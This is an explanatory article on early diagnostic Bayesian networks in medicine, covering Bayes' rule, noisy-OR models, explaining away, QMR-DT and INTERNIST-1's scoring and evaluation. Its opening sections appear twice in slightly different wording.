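# Large diagnostic Bayesian networks in medicine, from INTERNIST-1 to QMR-DT

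## What a diagnostic network is and what checking one involves

A diagnostic Bayesian network is a computer model of which diseases cause which symptoms, and how often. A program uses it to work out how probable each disease is in a particular patient. The large early networks in medicine date from the 1980s and early 1990s. Their medical content, most of which physicians supplied by hand, consisted of a list of findings for each disease and a number for each finding on the list. A finding is any symptom, sign, item of history or test result that a physician can record as present or absent. These lists and numbers make up the program's knowledge base, which the builders kept separate from the procedure that calculates with it.

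The knowledge base is explicit, so a sceptical doctor can look up the number that links a disease to a finding. It is much less clear that doing so lets the doctor judge the program's diagnosis.

### Bayes' rule and the differential diagnosis

A physician with a breathless patient usually considers several diseases at once. This list is the differential diagnosis, and each new test result should make some of the diseases more likely and others less likely. *Effect of Teaching Bayesian Methods Using Learning by Concept*, the report of a randomised trial with medical students, describes Bayes' rule as the optimal way to revise these likelihoods, and notes that practising clinicians rarely calculate anything explicitly.

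The rule starts from a prior probability, the probability of the disease before anyone takes the finding into account. It also needs to know how often people with the disease show the finding, and how often people without it do. The result is the posterior probability. In odds the whole thing is one multiplication:

posterior odds = prior odds × P(finding | disease) / P(finding | no disease)

The upright bar means "given", and the fraction is the likelihood ratio. Whiting, Davenport and colleagues (2015) reproduce a standard exercise in *How well do health professionals interpret diagnostic information?* Of 1,000 women, ten have breast cancer, and eight of those ten have a positive mammogram. Of the 990 women without cancer, 99 also have a positive mammogram. Eight of the 107 women with a positive mammogram therefore have cancer, so a woman with a positive result has about a 7.5% chance of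 cancer.

Many clinicians get calculations like this wrong even when given every number. In the 13 studies where Whiting and colleagues could count correct answers, between 0% and 61% of participants reached the right posterior, and the usual mistake was overestimating it. Parisien, Drost and colleagues (2026), in *Musculoskeletal surgeons use mixed reasoning rather than pure Bayesian strategies*, found that only 11% of surgeons properly weighed a low prior against a positive CT scan of a wrist bone. Clinicians often get the prior wrong too. In the survey reported in *Accuracy of Practitioner Estimates of Probability of Diagnosis Before and After Testing*, practitioners overestimated the probability of disease by 2 to 10 times, mostly because their priors were too high.

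This evidence is a decent reason to have a machine do the arithmetic, but it also suggests that people may have trouble checking the machine's work.

### Diseases above, findings below

A Bayesian network (called a "belief network" in older papers) is a graph of uncertain quantities, in which arrows mark direct dependence and probabilities give its strength. In *Probabilistic Diagnosis Using a Reformulation of the INTERNIST-1/QMR Knowledge Base*, Shwe, Middleton and colleagues (1991) used a simple version with two layers. The top layer contains diseases, each with its prior probability, and the bottom layer contains findings. Every arrow runs from a disease to a finding it can cause, so no arrows connect diseases to each other or findings to each other. Each missing arrow represents an assumption of a kind of independence.

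Findings with many possible causes are the awkward part. If ten diseases can cause a fever, a complete table needs a probability of fever for every combination of the ten, which is 1,024 numbers for one finding. The noisy-OR rule brings this down to ten. Each disease that is present gets its own independent chance to cause the finding, and the finding is absent only if all of them fail. Heckerman (1989), in *A Tractable Inference Algorithm for Diagnosing Multiple Diseases*, derives the formula from exactly this picture: multiply the chances of failure together, then subtract from one. He credits the computer scientist Judea Pearl with the name and Max Henrion, a decision analyst, with an important extension, the leak. The leak probability is the chance that a finding appears though none of the modelled diseases caused it. It covers false-positive laboratory tests, for instance, and diseases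 that nobody has entered yet. With it, the rule is

P(finding | diseases present) = 1 − (1 − leak) × (1 − p₁) × (1 − p₂) × …

where each disease that is present and has an arrow to the finding contributes one factor, and p is its chance of causing the finding.

### A network with two diseases and one finding

Suppose disease A has a prior of 0.02 and causes the finding with probability 0.5. Disease B has a prior of 0.001 and causes the finding with probability 0.8. The leak is 0.01. Whiting and colleagues found five studies in which people estimated posteriors better from counts of patients than from probabilities, so here is the network as counts in a million patients.

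| Diseases present | Patients | Chance of the finding | Patients with the finding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 979,020 | 0.01 | 9,790 |
| A only | 19,980 | 1 − 0.99 × 0.5 = 0.505 | 10,090 |
| B only | 980 | 1 − 0.99 × 0.2 = 0.802 | 786 |
| Both | 20 | 1 − 0.99 × 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.901 | 18 |

In total, 20,684 patients have the finding. Of these, 10,108 have A, with or without B, so the finding raises the probability of A from 0.02 to about 0.49. B is present in 804 of the 20,684, so its probability rises from 0.001 to about 0.04.

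A separate test then confirms B. That leaves the 804 patients with B, 18 of whom have A. The probability of A drops to about 0.02, roughly where it started, although nobody has tested for A. This effect is called explaining away. Because B accounts for the finding, the finding is now only weak evidence of A.

Ambuehl, Bhui and Thysen (2026) give the formal condition for explaining away in *Mental Models of Causal Structure in Economics and Psychology*. It happens when a finding's likelihood ratio for one cause is smaller if the other cause is present than if it is absent. In the example, the ratio for A is 0.505/0.01, or about 50, if the patient doesn't have B, and 0.901/0.802, or about 1.1, if the patient does. The ratio always shrinks under noisy-OR, but some real causes behave differently. If a finding appeared only when both diseases were present, confirming one would make the other more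 likely, which noisy-OR cannot represent.

The whole model has five numbers, and none of them is hard to understand. I doubt many readers would have guessed the answers, though.

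## What a diagnostic network is and what checking one involves

A diagnostic Bayesian network is a computer model of which diseases cause which symptoms, and how often. A program uses it to work out how probable each disease is in a particular patient. The large early ones in medicine date from the 1980s and early 1990s. Physicians supplied most of their medical content by hand, listing the findings for each disease and giving each finding on the list a number. A finding is any symptom, sign, item of the patient's history or test result that a physician can record as present or absent. The lists and numbers make up the program's knowledge base, which the builders kept separate from the procedure that calculates with it.

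Because the knowledge base is explicit, a sceptical doctor can look up the number that links a disease to a finding. It is much less clear that this lets the doctor judge the program's diagnosis.

### Bayes' rule and the differential diagnosis

A physician seeing a breathless patient usually considers several diseases at once. The list of these diseases is called the differential diagnosis, and each new test result should make some of them more probable and others less. *Effect of Teaching Bayesian Methods Using Learning by Concept*, the report of a randomised trial with medical students, describes Bayes' rule as the optimal way to update these probabilities, and notes that practising clinicians rarely calculate them explicitly.

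The rule starts from a prior probability, the probability of the disease before anyone takes the finding into account. It also requires two rates: how often people with the disease show the finding, and how often people without it do. The result is the posterior probability. In odds the whole thing is one multiplication:

posterior odds = prior odds × P(finding | disease) / P(finding | no disease)

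The upright bar means "given", and the fraction is the likelihood ratio. *How well do health professionals interpret diagnostic information?* (Whiting, Davenport and colleagues, 2015) reproduces a typical exercise. Ten women in 1,000 have breast cancer. Eight of those ten have a positive mammogram, as do 99 of the 990 women without cancer. Eight of the 107 women with positive results therefore have cancer, so a woman with a positive mammogram has about a 7.5% chance of cancer.

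Many clinicians get calculations like this wrong even when given every number. Whiting and colleagues found that between 0% and 61% of participants reached the right posterior across the 13 studies that reported correct answers, and that the usual mistake was to overestimate it. *Musculoskeletal surgeons use mixed reasoning rather than pure Bayesian strategies* (Parisien, Drost and colleagues, 2026) found that only 11% of surgeons gave a low prior its proper weight against a positive CT scan of a wrist bone. Clinicians often get the prior wrong too. In the survey reported in *Accuracy of Practitioner Estimates of Probability of Diagnosis Before and After Testing*, practitioners overestimated the probability of disease by 2 to 10 times, mostly because their priors were too high.

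This evidence makes a decent case for giving the arithmetic to a machine, but it also gives reason to doubt how well the people who have to check the machine's work could do so.

### Diseases above, findings below

A Bayesian network (older papers often call it a "belief network") is a graph of uncertain quantities. Arrows mark direct dependence, and probabilities give its strength. Shwe, Middleton and colleagues (1991) used a simple two-layer version in *Probabilistic Diagnosis Using a Reformulation of the INTERNIST-1/QMR Knowledge Base*. The top layer contains diseases, each with a prior probability, and the bottom layer contains findings. Every arrow runs from a disease to a finding that it can cause. There are no arrows between diseases or between findings, and leaving out an arrow amounts to asserting a kind of independence.

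A finding with many possible causes needs a large probability table. If ten diseases can cause a fever, a complete table needs a probability of fever for every combination of the ten, which is 1,024 numbers. The noisy-OR rule reduces this to ten, one for each disease. It assumes that each disease present has an independent chance of causing the finding, and that the finding is absent only if all of them fail to cause it. Heckerman (1989), in *A Tractable Inference Algorithm for Diagnosing Multiple Diseases*, derives the formula from these assumptions. The probability of the finding is one minus the product of the chances that each disease present fails to cause it.

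Heckerman credits the computer scientist Judea Pearl with the name, and Max Henrion, who worked on decision analysis, with an extension that practical systems need. This is the leak probability, the chance that a finding appears though none of the modelled diseases caused it. It covers false-positive laboratory tests, for instance, and diseases that nobody has entered yet. With it, the rule is

P(finding | diseases present) = 1 − (1 − leak) × (1 − p₁) × (1 − p₂) × …

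where each disease that is present and has an arrow to the finding contributes one factor, and p is its chance of causing the finding.

### A network with two diseases and one finding

Suppose disease A has a prior of 0.02 and causes the finding with probability 0.5. Disease B is rarer, with a prior of 0.001, but causes the finding with probability 0.8. The leak is 0.01. Whiting and colleagues found five studies in which people estimated posteriors better from counts of patients than from probabilities, so the table shows the network as counts in a population of a million patients.

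| Diseases present | Patients | Chance of the finding | Patients with the finding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 979,020 | 0.01 | 9,790 |
| A only | 19,980 | 1 − 0.99 × 0.5 = 0.505 | 10,090 |
| B only | 980 | 1 − 0.99 × 0.2 = 0.802 | 786 |
| Both | 20 | 1 − 0.99 × 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.901 | 18 |

Altogether, 20,684 patients have the finding. Of these, 10,108 have A, with or without B, so the finding raises the probability of A from 0.02 to about 0.49. Similarly, 804 of the 20,684 have B, so the finding raises the probability of B from 0.001 to about 0.04.

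Suppose a separate test then confirms B. That leaves the 804 patients with B, 18 of whom also have A. The probability of A drops to about 0.02, roughly where it started, even though nobody has tested for A. This effect is called explaining away. Because B accounts for the finding, the finding now provides little evidence of A.

*Mental Models of Causal Structure in Economics and Psychology* (Ambuehl, Bhui and Thysen, 2026) gives the formal condition for explaining away, which is that a finding's likelihood ratio for one cause is smaller when the other cause is present than when it is absent. In the example, the ratio for A is 0.505/0.01, or about 50, if the patient doesn't have B, and 0.901/0.802, or about 1.1, if the patient does. Under noisy-OR the ratio always shrinks like this. Some real causes behave differently. If a finding appeared only when both diseases were present, confirming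 one would make the other more likely, and noisy-OR cannot represent that.

The model has only five numbers, all easy to understand, but few people would guess the results from them. B has the stronger link to the finding, yet it is about one-twelfth as probable as A once the finding is present. Nearly half the patients with the finding (47%) have neither disease. The results also depend heavily on the leak. With a leak of 0.001, the finding would raise the probability of A to 0.85, but with a leak of 0.05, it would raise it only to 0.17.

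Explaining away seems to be especially hard to anticipate. *Do LLMs Share Human-Like Biases?* (Dettki, Wu and Rehder, 2026) used answers from 48 undergraduates about networks of the same shape, with two causes and one effect. The students rated one cause only about 0.1 less probable when the other was present than when it was absent. In the example, the gap is about 0.49. The comparison is loose because the students were not given priors or link strengths, but Ambuehl and colleagues conclude from the wider literature that people usually adjust in the right direction but not far enough. Most of the 20-odd language models that Dettki and colleagues tested showed the effect much more strongly than the students did.

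An expert can also be surprised by what a network implies when he supplied its numbers himself. *Practical Issues in Constructing a Bayes' Belief Network* (Henrion, 1987) describes a network of about 30 nodes for root disorders of apple trees, built from the judgements of a plant pathologist with ten years' experience as a consultant. In some typical orchard scenarios, the pathologist valued a fungicide treatment well above what the network implied. After going through the calculation in detail, he decided that the network was right. This is only one expert and a small network, and his agreement is weaker evidence that the network was right than the recovery of treated trees would be.

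### Four things to check

When a program prints "disease A, 0.49", an auditor can ask whether the numbers in the model are defensible, whether its assumptions are true, whether 0.49 follows from the model, and whether anyone can follow the reasons for this patient's answer. A model can pass some of these checks and fail others.

To defend a number, one must know whether it came from a count of cases or an expert's judgement, and what question the expert was answering. Suppose a physician says that half of patients with A have the finding. If that half includes patients who would have had the finding anyway, the noisy-OR formula needs an adjustment, which Henrion supplies. The adjustment hardly matters with a leak of 0.01, but with a leak of 0.2, the unadjusted formula gives 0.6 instead of the 0.5 the physician meant.

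How exact a number has to be also depends on the case. In Henrion's orchard network, the weather made cold stress in the region 95% probable, but no reports of it had come in. The expert had estimated a 0.025 chance of there being no reports if there was cold stress, which lowered the posterior probability of cold stress to 0.33. An estimate of 0.1 would have given 0.67. Henrion points out that the result is this sensitive because the two pieces of evidence conflict.

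Checking the assumptions means looking at what the builders left out, and Shwe and colleagues openly acknowledge omissions. Aortic stenosis, a narrowed heart valve, greatly raises the chance of heart failure, but their network has no arrow between the two. They think noisy-OR suits diverticulitis and cancer of the right colon, which cause bleeding into the bowel by largely separate mechanisms. It suits myeloma and an overactive parathyroid gland less well, because both weaken the muscles by raising calcium in the blood. *Counterfactual diagnosis* (2019) defends noisy-OR in general terms. The rule amounts to assuming that one cause never blocks another, which is natural enough if a disease is by definition sufficient to produce its symptoms.

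Henrion had already asked his expert for all 18 probabilities for one symptom, so he could test the noisy-OR shortcut directly. Noisy-OR estimated them from five probabilities, with errors of at most 0.15.

A missing arrow can cause a much larger error than that. If half of all patients with B also have A as a complication, but the network has no arrow from B to A, it will still give A a probability of 0.02 once a test confirms B. The true probability is about 0.53. Reviewing the individual numbers would not reveal the error, because the two priors, the two link strengths and the leak can all stay unchanged.

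Checking whether the printed probability follows from the model is a matter of arithmetic, which can be done by hand for two diseases. QMR-DT, the network that Shwe and colleagues built, has hundreds of diseases and far too many combinations to list, so their program estimated the answer by random sampling. They therefore distinguish the model from the algorithm, and warn that after a limited run the estimates may differ significantly from the probabilities the model implies. A doctor could not detect such a difference from the printed number alone.

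Explaining the network's answer for one patient is a separate task. *Most Relevant Explanation in Bayesian Networks* (2014) distinguishes explaining the model, explaining the reasoning and explaining the evidence, and *A Taxonomy of Explainable Bayesian Networks* (Derks and de Waal, 2021) adds explaining decisions. The model is easier to explain than the reasoning, because an expert can inspect a diagram. *Most Relevant Explanation* describes the reasoning as harder to explain than that of programs that imitate human thinking, because the calculation follows the norms of probability instead. With A and B, one sentence is enough, "B already accounts for the finding." With thirty findings and dozens of diseases that could account for them, it is not obvious what that sentence would be.

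This last check also matters to the US Food and Drug Administration. One of its criteria for decision-support software is that a health professional should be able to "independently review the basis" for a recommendation and not rely primarily on the software. The agency's current guidance, *Clinical Decision Support Software*, is dated January 29, 2026.

None of the four checks establishes that the diagnosis was right. *Model Transparency and Validation*, a good-practice report on health-care models, similarly distinguishes expert review of a model's structure and assumptions, and verification of its code, from comparison with real results. It counts that comparison among the strongest forms of validation. A program with doubtful numbers may still do well on real cases, and a doctor can't tell from a good record on past cases whether to believe the program's answer about the current patient.

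### The systems and their dates

INTERNIST-1 was developed at the University of Pittsburgh in the 1970s as an experimental aid to diagnosis in general internal medicine. It ranked diseases by scores that only resembled probabilities, so it was not a Bayesian network. Its successor, Quick Medical Reference (QMR), followed in 1985. QMR ran on a personal computer and used a new scoring procedure with an extended version of the same knowledge base. In *Problem Formulation as the Reduction of a Decision Model*, Heckerman and Horvitz (1990) estimate that over 25 person-years of work went into that knowledge base.

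A group centred on Stanford University then turned this knowledge into a two-layer noisy-OR network and named it QMR-DT, for "decision theoretic". Shwe and colleagues published the design in 1991. Despite the "QMR" in the name, they used INTERNIST-1's knowledge base from about 1986, with 534 adult diseases, 4,040 findings and 40,740 arrows between them.

Pathfinder, a network from the same period, covers only the pathology of lymph nodes. Its builders could assume that a specimen shows a single disease, because lymph node diseases that occur together usually affect different nodes or different regions of one node. Patients in general internal medicine often have several diseases at once, so QMR-DT has to allow for any combination of them.

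## INTERNIST-1: diagnosis by adding up scores

Jack Myers chaired the department of medicine at the University of Pittsburgh from 1955 to 1970. In *The background of INTERNIST I and QMR*, he recalls realizing by the end of his tenure that internal medicine had grown too large for any one person to know, and that busy practitioners often failed to consider the right disease, particularly an unusual one, even when they knew the relevant facts. A computer's memory could deal with the first problem, and he wondered whether a computer could also help with the second.

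Jack Myers had only a layman's knowledge of computers, and Harry Pople, the computer scientist who joined him, knew nothing about medicine. Pople had worked closely with Herbert Simon, who studied how chess masters and other experts solve hard problems. *A History of the INTERNIST-1 and Quick Medical Reference (QMR) Computer-Assisted Diagnosis* (Miller, 2010) describes how Pople applied Simon's methods by having Myers think aloud while working through difficult cases. Most came from published clinicopathological conferences (CPCs), at which an invited expert reasons toward a diagnosis and a pathologist then gives the correct one. After dozens of these sessions, Myers felt he had been through a kind of psychoanalysis, and people jokingly called the project "Jack in the box". Randolph Miller, a second-year medical student who could program, joined in 1973 and helped the two men understand each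 other.

### Why the first design failed

Pople's first program searched a network of bodily processes that Myers had described, looking for a disease from which chains of cause and effect led to all the patient's findings. Pople (1982), in *Heuristic Methods for Imposing Structure on Ill-Structured Problems*, explains why this search is slow. In his simplified example network, nine routes lead from pallor to cirrhosis of the liver, and some causes lie five steps from the finding. In a fuller network the distance could be a dozen steps or more. The program would have to search outwards from every finding to discover where the chains met.

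According to Miller, running times grew exponentially with the number of findings. If the patient had two unrelated diseases, or one finding that no disease accounted for, the search for a single explanation did not converge. Myers remembers that the program was slow and often got stuck in loops. The group abandoned the design after about a year.

The replacement was much cruder. For each disease, it stored a profile, which listed the findings reported in that disease but mostly left out how the disease produces them. This made the search manageable but discarded the information a program would need to determine whether a disease had caused a finding.

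The program was first called DIALOG, and by 1975 its profiles covered about half the major diseases of internal medicine (Pople, Myers and Miller, *DIALOG*, 1975). *INTERNIST-1, An Experimental Computer-Based Diagnostic Consultant for General Internal Medicine* (Miller, Pople and Myers, 1982) gives the fullest description of the finished system. By then the group had spent 15 person-years compiling over 500 disease profiles and about 3,550 findings from the medical literature and expert advice. The knowledge base also recorded about 2,600 links between diseases (for example, one may cause another or predispose to it) and some 6,500 relations between findings, such as that a patient with infrequent periods must be female.

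### Three numbers and a points table

Every finding in a disease's profile has two numbers. The evoking strength is how strongly a physician who sees the finding should consider the disease as its explanation. The frequency estimates how often patients with the disease have the finding. Each finding also has an import, which is the same for every disease and measures how much the finding needs explaining. Myers gives the examples of a massively enlarged spleen, with an import of 5, and loss of appetite, with an import of 1.

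The program converts each number to points. The table gives the verbal meanings in shortened form, with the points in brackets.

| Number | Evoking strength | Frequency | Import |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Finding too common to suggest a diagnosis (+1) | | |
| 1 | Disease is a rare cause of the finding (+4) | Rare in the disease (−1) | Usually unimportant (−2) |
| 2 | Disease causes a substantial minority of instances (+10) | In a substantial minority of cases (−4) | Can often be ignored (−6) |
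| 3 | Disease is the commonest cause, but not overwhelmingly (+20) | In roughly half of cases (−7) | Of medium importance (−10) |
| 4 | Disease is the overwhelming cause (+40) | In the substantial majority (−15) | Can only rarely be disregarded (−20) |
| 5 | Finding is enough to establish the disease (+80) | In essentially all cases (−30) | Must be explained (−40) |

INTERNIST-1 adds evoking-strength points to a disease's score for each finding that the patient has and the disease's profile lists. It subtracts frequency points for each listed finding that the patient is known not to have, and import points for each finding that the patient has but the profile doesn't list. Findings nobody has asked about don't affect the score.

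Miller and colleagues print the whole profile of alcoholic hepatitis, an inflammation of the liver caused by drinking, so a reader can score a patient by hand. Suppose the patient is a chronic alcoholic with jaundice, and a liver biopsy shows Mallory bodies, which are clumps of damaged protein in the liver cells. The patient's appetite is normal. The patient also has one finding of import 3 that the profile doesn't list.

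| Entry | Number used | Points |
|---|---|---|
| Chronic alcoholism, present | Evoking strength 2 | +10 |
| Jaundice, present | Evoking strength 1 | +4 |
| Mallory bodies, present | Evoking strength 3 | +20 |
| Loss of appetite, absent | Frequency 4 | −15 |
| Finding missing from the profile | Import 3 | −10 |
| Total | | 9 |

The normal appetite subtracts 15 points from the score for alcoholic hepatitis, although a poor one would have added only a single point. Loss of appetite occurs in so many illnesses that it hardly suggests any of them, but most patients with alcoholic hepatitis have it.

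Adding points is similar to applying Bayes' rule to independent findings. The odds form of the rule multiplies one likelihood ratio after another, and taking logarithms turns the multiplication into addition. Unlike a likelihood ratio, however, an evoking strength depends partly on how common the disease is, because it compares the disease with everything else that could cause the finding. Pople likens it to a posterior probability. Adding up ten evoking strengths therefore raises a common disease's score ten times for being common, whereas Bayes' rule would count the prior once.

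Miller and colleagues call the numbers a shorthand for judgement, since the literature rarely contained true quantities. The frequencies had some support in published case series. The evoking strengths came mainly from Myers and other senior clinicians, and it isn't obvious what to check them against. Heckerman and Miller, in *Towards a Better Understanding of the INTERNIST-1 Knowledge Base*, consider two probabilistic meanings for them, one based on their definition and the other on how the scoring uses them. The points in the table roughly follow a rule of thumb that Pople explains in a note. Two findings of one strength should be worth one finding of the next strength up, so two of strength 4 should be worth one of strength 5.

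### Deciding which diseases compete

When diseases are sorted by score, the top two may be rival explanations of the same jaundice, or a liver disease and a heart disease that the patient has at the same time. At first the designers hoped to distinguish these cases with a fixed classification of diseases, but a strict hierarchy allowed each disease only one place. Infectious mononucleosis, for example, belongs in two places because it is an infection of both the liver and the lymph nodes.

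INTERNIST-1 used a partitioning rule to decide which diseases were competing diagnoses. Two diseases compete if together they explain no more of the findings than one of them does alone.

Suppose a patient has jaundice, fever and a cough. The profile of alcoholic hepatitis lists jaundice and fever, so it leaves the cough unexplained. Another liver disease, whose profile lists only jaundice, leaves both the fever and the cough unexplained. The two liver diseases compete, because adding the second to the first explains nothing more. A lung disease that lists fever and cough doesn't compete with alcoholic hepatitis, because together they explain all three findings, and the patient may have both.

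The designers called the leading disease and its competitors a problem area. If the leader is at least 90 points ahead of its nearest competitor, the program "concludes" it, meaning that it records the disease as a definite diagnosis. This threshold is slightly higher than the 80 points given for a finding that establishes a disease by itself. The leader's own score doesn't matter, so alcoholic hepatitis with 9 points would be a definite diagnosis if its nearest competitor had −81.

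This imitates how physicians diagnose by exclusion, and some evidence supports it. Sherman, in a 1981 master's thesis at MIT, rebuilt the method for birth defects and compared it with a version of another program, which accepted a diagnosis when its score passed a fixed threshold. According to the results Pople quotes, the INTERNIST method identified the correct syndrome in 34 of 35 cases and reached no conclusion in the other. The fixed threshold gave the correct syndrome in 30 cases and an incorrect one in two. The differences in errors were not statistically significant, and birth defects are a far narrower subject than internal medicine.

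### Questions, conclusions and leftovers

When no disease is far enough ahead, the program asks questions, which it chooses according to how close the scores are. If five or more diseases are within 45 points of the top, it tries to rule some out by asking about findings with high frequency numbers, since a "no" to one of these takes many points off a disease's score. If there are two to four, it asks questions that would help distinguish between them. If the runner-up is 46 to 89 points behind, it looks for support for the top disease by asking about findings with high evoking strengths for it. It asks all the useful questions about the patient's history before any about the physical examination, and leaves expensive or invasive tests until last.

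Once the program concludes a disease, it removes every finding in that disease's profile from scoring and starts again on the rest. Diseases linked to the concluded one receive a bonus of 20 points times the frequency number on the link. After a conclusion of alcoholic hepatitis, for example, one form of cirrhosis gets 60 points, as much as three findings of evoking strength 3. The program stops when no remaining finding has an import above 2. If it runs out of useful questions while pursuing a leader, it concludes the leader anyway. If it runs out at any other point, it defers the problem and prints the candidates in order of score.

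*Internist-I transcript* (Pople, 1982) follows one patient through this process. The patient, an alcoholic man who had been in contact with small wild animals, had fever, jaundice, aching muscles and signs of kidney failure. The hospital's doctors had correctly diagnosed leptospirosis, a bacterial infection that people catch from animals. After the user entered 25 findings, the program formed a first problem area of five liver diseases and temporarily set aside some findings, including the contact with animals.

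The program then asked four questions about abdominal pain, and the answer to each was no. This lowered the scores of the liver diseases so much that leptospirosis ranked first, with sarcoidosis, an inflammatory disease, as its only competitor. The patient's shaking chills distinguished between the two, and a positive blood test for the leptospirosis bacterium confirmed the diagnosis. The program removed the findings that leptospirosis explained, considered the jaundice and the enlarged liver next, and eventually concluded that the infection had affected the liver too. It then asked 20 or more questions about the kidneys without reaching a conclusion.

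Pople thinks most experienced physicians would have considered leptospirosis from the outset because of the animals. The program instead reached the right diagnosis because the patient's abdomen didn't hurt. This is odd reasoning, although the transcript shows every step and a physician could follow each one.

### Nineteen cases from 1969

For the first systematic test, Miller and colleagues used CPC cases from Massachusetts General Hospital. They chose cases from 1969, none of which they had run before, and left the knowledge base unchanged throughout the test. They reviewed 42 cases and kept the 19 whose major diagnoses were all in the knowledge base. These 19 patients had 43 major diagnoses in total.

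The evaluation compared INTERNIST-1's diagnoses with those of the hospital's clinicians and the case discussants, the experts who had discussed each case at the conference. A diagnosis could be definitive, or tentative if the disease was first on an unresolved list.

| Result | INTERNIST-1 | Hospital clinicians | Case discussants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct, definitive | 17 | 23 | 29 |
| Correct, tentative | 8 | 5 | 6 |
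| Missed | 18 | 15 | 8 |
| Incorrect, definitive | 5 | 8 | 11 |
| Incorrect, tentative | 6 | 5 | 2 |

Counting both kinds of correct diagnosis, the program found 25 of the 43, the clinicians 28 and the discussants 35. The program made the fewest definitive diagnoses, 22 against 40 for the discussants. Roughly a quarter of each group's definitive diagnoses were wrong. When the program made a wrong definitive diagnosis, the discussants also made a wrong one four times out of five.

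This is impressive for a program that adds up points, but the selection of cases favored it. Miller and colleagues estimated that the knowledge base covered 70–75% of the major diagnoses in internal medicine. If a typical case has three major diagnoses, the chance that all three are covered is at best 0.75³, or 42%, close to the share of cases they could use. They excluded the rest as an unfair test, which is reasonable if the aim is to study the method. But a physician with a puzzling patient can't know beforehand that the answer is in the knowledge base, and the clinicians and discussants had no such guarantee either. Project members had also read the final diagnoses before entering any cases, so whoever decided how to describe the findings may have known the correct diagnoses.

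### What went wrong

Miller and colleagues classified the causes of the program's errors. Some were in the knowledge base, such as an omission from a profile or an incorrect number, and others were in the program itself. The most common cause was attributing a finding to the wrong disease, which happened six times. No other cause occurred more than three times.

The main example is case 17-1969, a patient with hypokalaemia, an abnormally low level of potassium in the blood. The program had diagnosed hepatic encephalopathy, a disturbance of the brain caused by liver failure. Hypokalaemia was in that disease's profile, so the program counted it as explained. But low potassium helps to cause hepatic encephalopathy. The program should have looked for a separate cause of the low potassium, but it removed the finding that would have started that search.

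The error came from the design of the profiles, not from a wrong number. Profiles listed the factors that predispose a patient to a disease together with the disease's effects, and nothing in the knowledge base distinguished the two. The profile of alcoholic hepatitis also listed chronic alcoholism alongside jaundice. Once the program concluded that a patient had alcoholic hepatitis, it treated the alcoholism as explained and no longer counted it as evidence for any other disease.

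Pople describes a related problem. Portal hypertension, which is high pressure in the vein that supplies the liver, can make a patient vomit blood, but only by causing swollen veins in the gullet. The profile listed both the swollen veins and the vomiting, so the program could attribute the vomiting to portal hypertension even when the patient's gullet was normal, and might miss a bleeding ulcer.

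Three other limits came from how the program represented a patient. One was that it could not take account of when findings appeared, because the user entered them all as a single list. Miller gives the example of appendicitis, in which pain typically starts around the navel, moves to the lower right of the abdomen some hours later and is followed by fever. A patient with long-standing Crohn's disease might have the same pains and fever in a different order over a much longer period. The two patients' entries would be identical apart from the words "acute" and "chronic".

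INTERNIST-1 could not reason about anatomy either. In Case 23-1969, it could not distinguish between the pancreas and the liver as the source of pressure on the patient's stomach. It diagnosed a liver cancer, but the patient had pancreatitis. Problems with severity caused two other failures, one of which involved how low a patient's potassium was.

### Checking a score and predicting an answer

Anyone with the disease's profile, the import values and the points table could check its score, as in the example of alcoholic hepatitis. A physician who disagreed with one of the numbers could calculate how much changing it would affect the score. Miller printed the knowledge base for Myers every month, and it ran to several hundred pages. During a consultation, the program also listed the findings that the leading disease explained and those that the program had set aside.

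Even so, a physician who checked every number could still be surprised by the diagnosis. Miller and colleagues stress that the program's behaviour depended mainly on the partitioning rule and the rules for concluding a diagnosis, and less on the scoring.

Bilirubin is the pigment that causes jaundice. Patients with a high level of its conjugated form in the blood usually have it in the urine too, so the two tests give much the same information, but alcoholic hepatitis gets 10 points for each. Jaundice and dark urine, which often have the same cause, add 4 points each. Even if all four evoking strengths are accurate, the disease gets 28 points for what is largely one fact, compared with 20 for Mallory bodies in a biopsy. Miller and colleagues acknowledge that this fault unfairly favors the most common explanation for a group of related findings.

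Diseases with long profiles had a similar advantage. Myers found that diseases affecting many organs scored too high against local ones because their profiles listed more findings, so he had to divide diseases such as lupus into separate entries for the kidney, the brain and other organs.

If a finding is missing from a disease's profile, the disease loses points twice when a patient has that finding. If someone had left Mallory bodies out of the profile of alcoholic hepatitis, the disease would lose the 20 points it got for them in the example, and the program would subtract another 20 for leaving them unexplained if their import was 4. The score would drop from 9 to −31. To catch the omission, a reviewer reading the profile would have to notice that the finding was missing.

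The order in which the physician entered facts could also affect the diagnosis, because the program could not withdraw a conclusion. Suppose a disease is 95 points ahead of its nearest competitor before counting that the patient lacks a finding essentially everyone with the disease has. If the physician enters this absence at the start, the lead is only 65 points and the program keeps asking questions. If the physician enters it after the program has concluded the disease, the diagnosis stands, any linked diseases keep their bonuses, and the findings the program removed stay removed. The order did not affect which diseases the program started with. Sherman works through an example in which entering two findings in either order gives the same set of diseases.

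The partitioning rule can produce stranger results. Suppose disease A explains four of a patient's findings and scores 60, while disease B explains three of the same four and scores 30. They compete, and A's lead of 30 points is too small for the program to conclude A. The patient then turns out to have a fifth finding, which has an import of 2 and appears only in B's profile, with an evoking strength of 1. B gains 4 points and A loses 6, so A's lead shrinks to 20.

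However, each disease now explains something that the other doesn't, so they no longer compete. If A has no other competitors, it is alone in its problem area, and the program concludes it at once under the rules that Miller and colleagues published. The program then removes A's four findings and stops, because the only finding left has an import of 2. Evidence for B has therefore led to a diagnosis of A. In Pople's account, the program first asks confirming questions about a lone candidate, which might expose the mistake. A physician probably couldn't predict any of this from the evoking strengths.

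### The authors' verdict, and CADUCEUS

Miller and colleagues wrote that the program had performed remarkably well for something so simple and ad hoc, but that it was not reliable enough for clinical use and remained a research tool. They called its handling of explanation "shallow" because a disease could account for anything on its profile, and the program had no causal reasoning to justify this. It was also slow to use. According to Miller, a case typically took a clinician 60 to 90 minutes, including the time to translate the findings into the program's fixed vocabulary.

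Work on a successor had begun well before the 1982 test. Pople (1977) reported in *The Formation of Composite Hypotheses in Diagnostic Problem Solving* that handling a patient's problems one at a time had led to the right diagnosis in the great majority of cases tried. He added that considering them together should be faster and would sometimes prevent a missed diagnosis. The new program was first called INTERNIST-II and later CADUCEUS.

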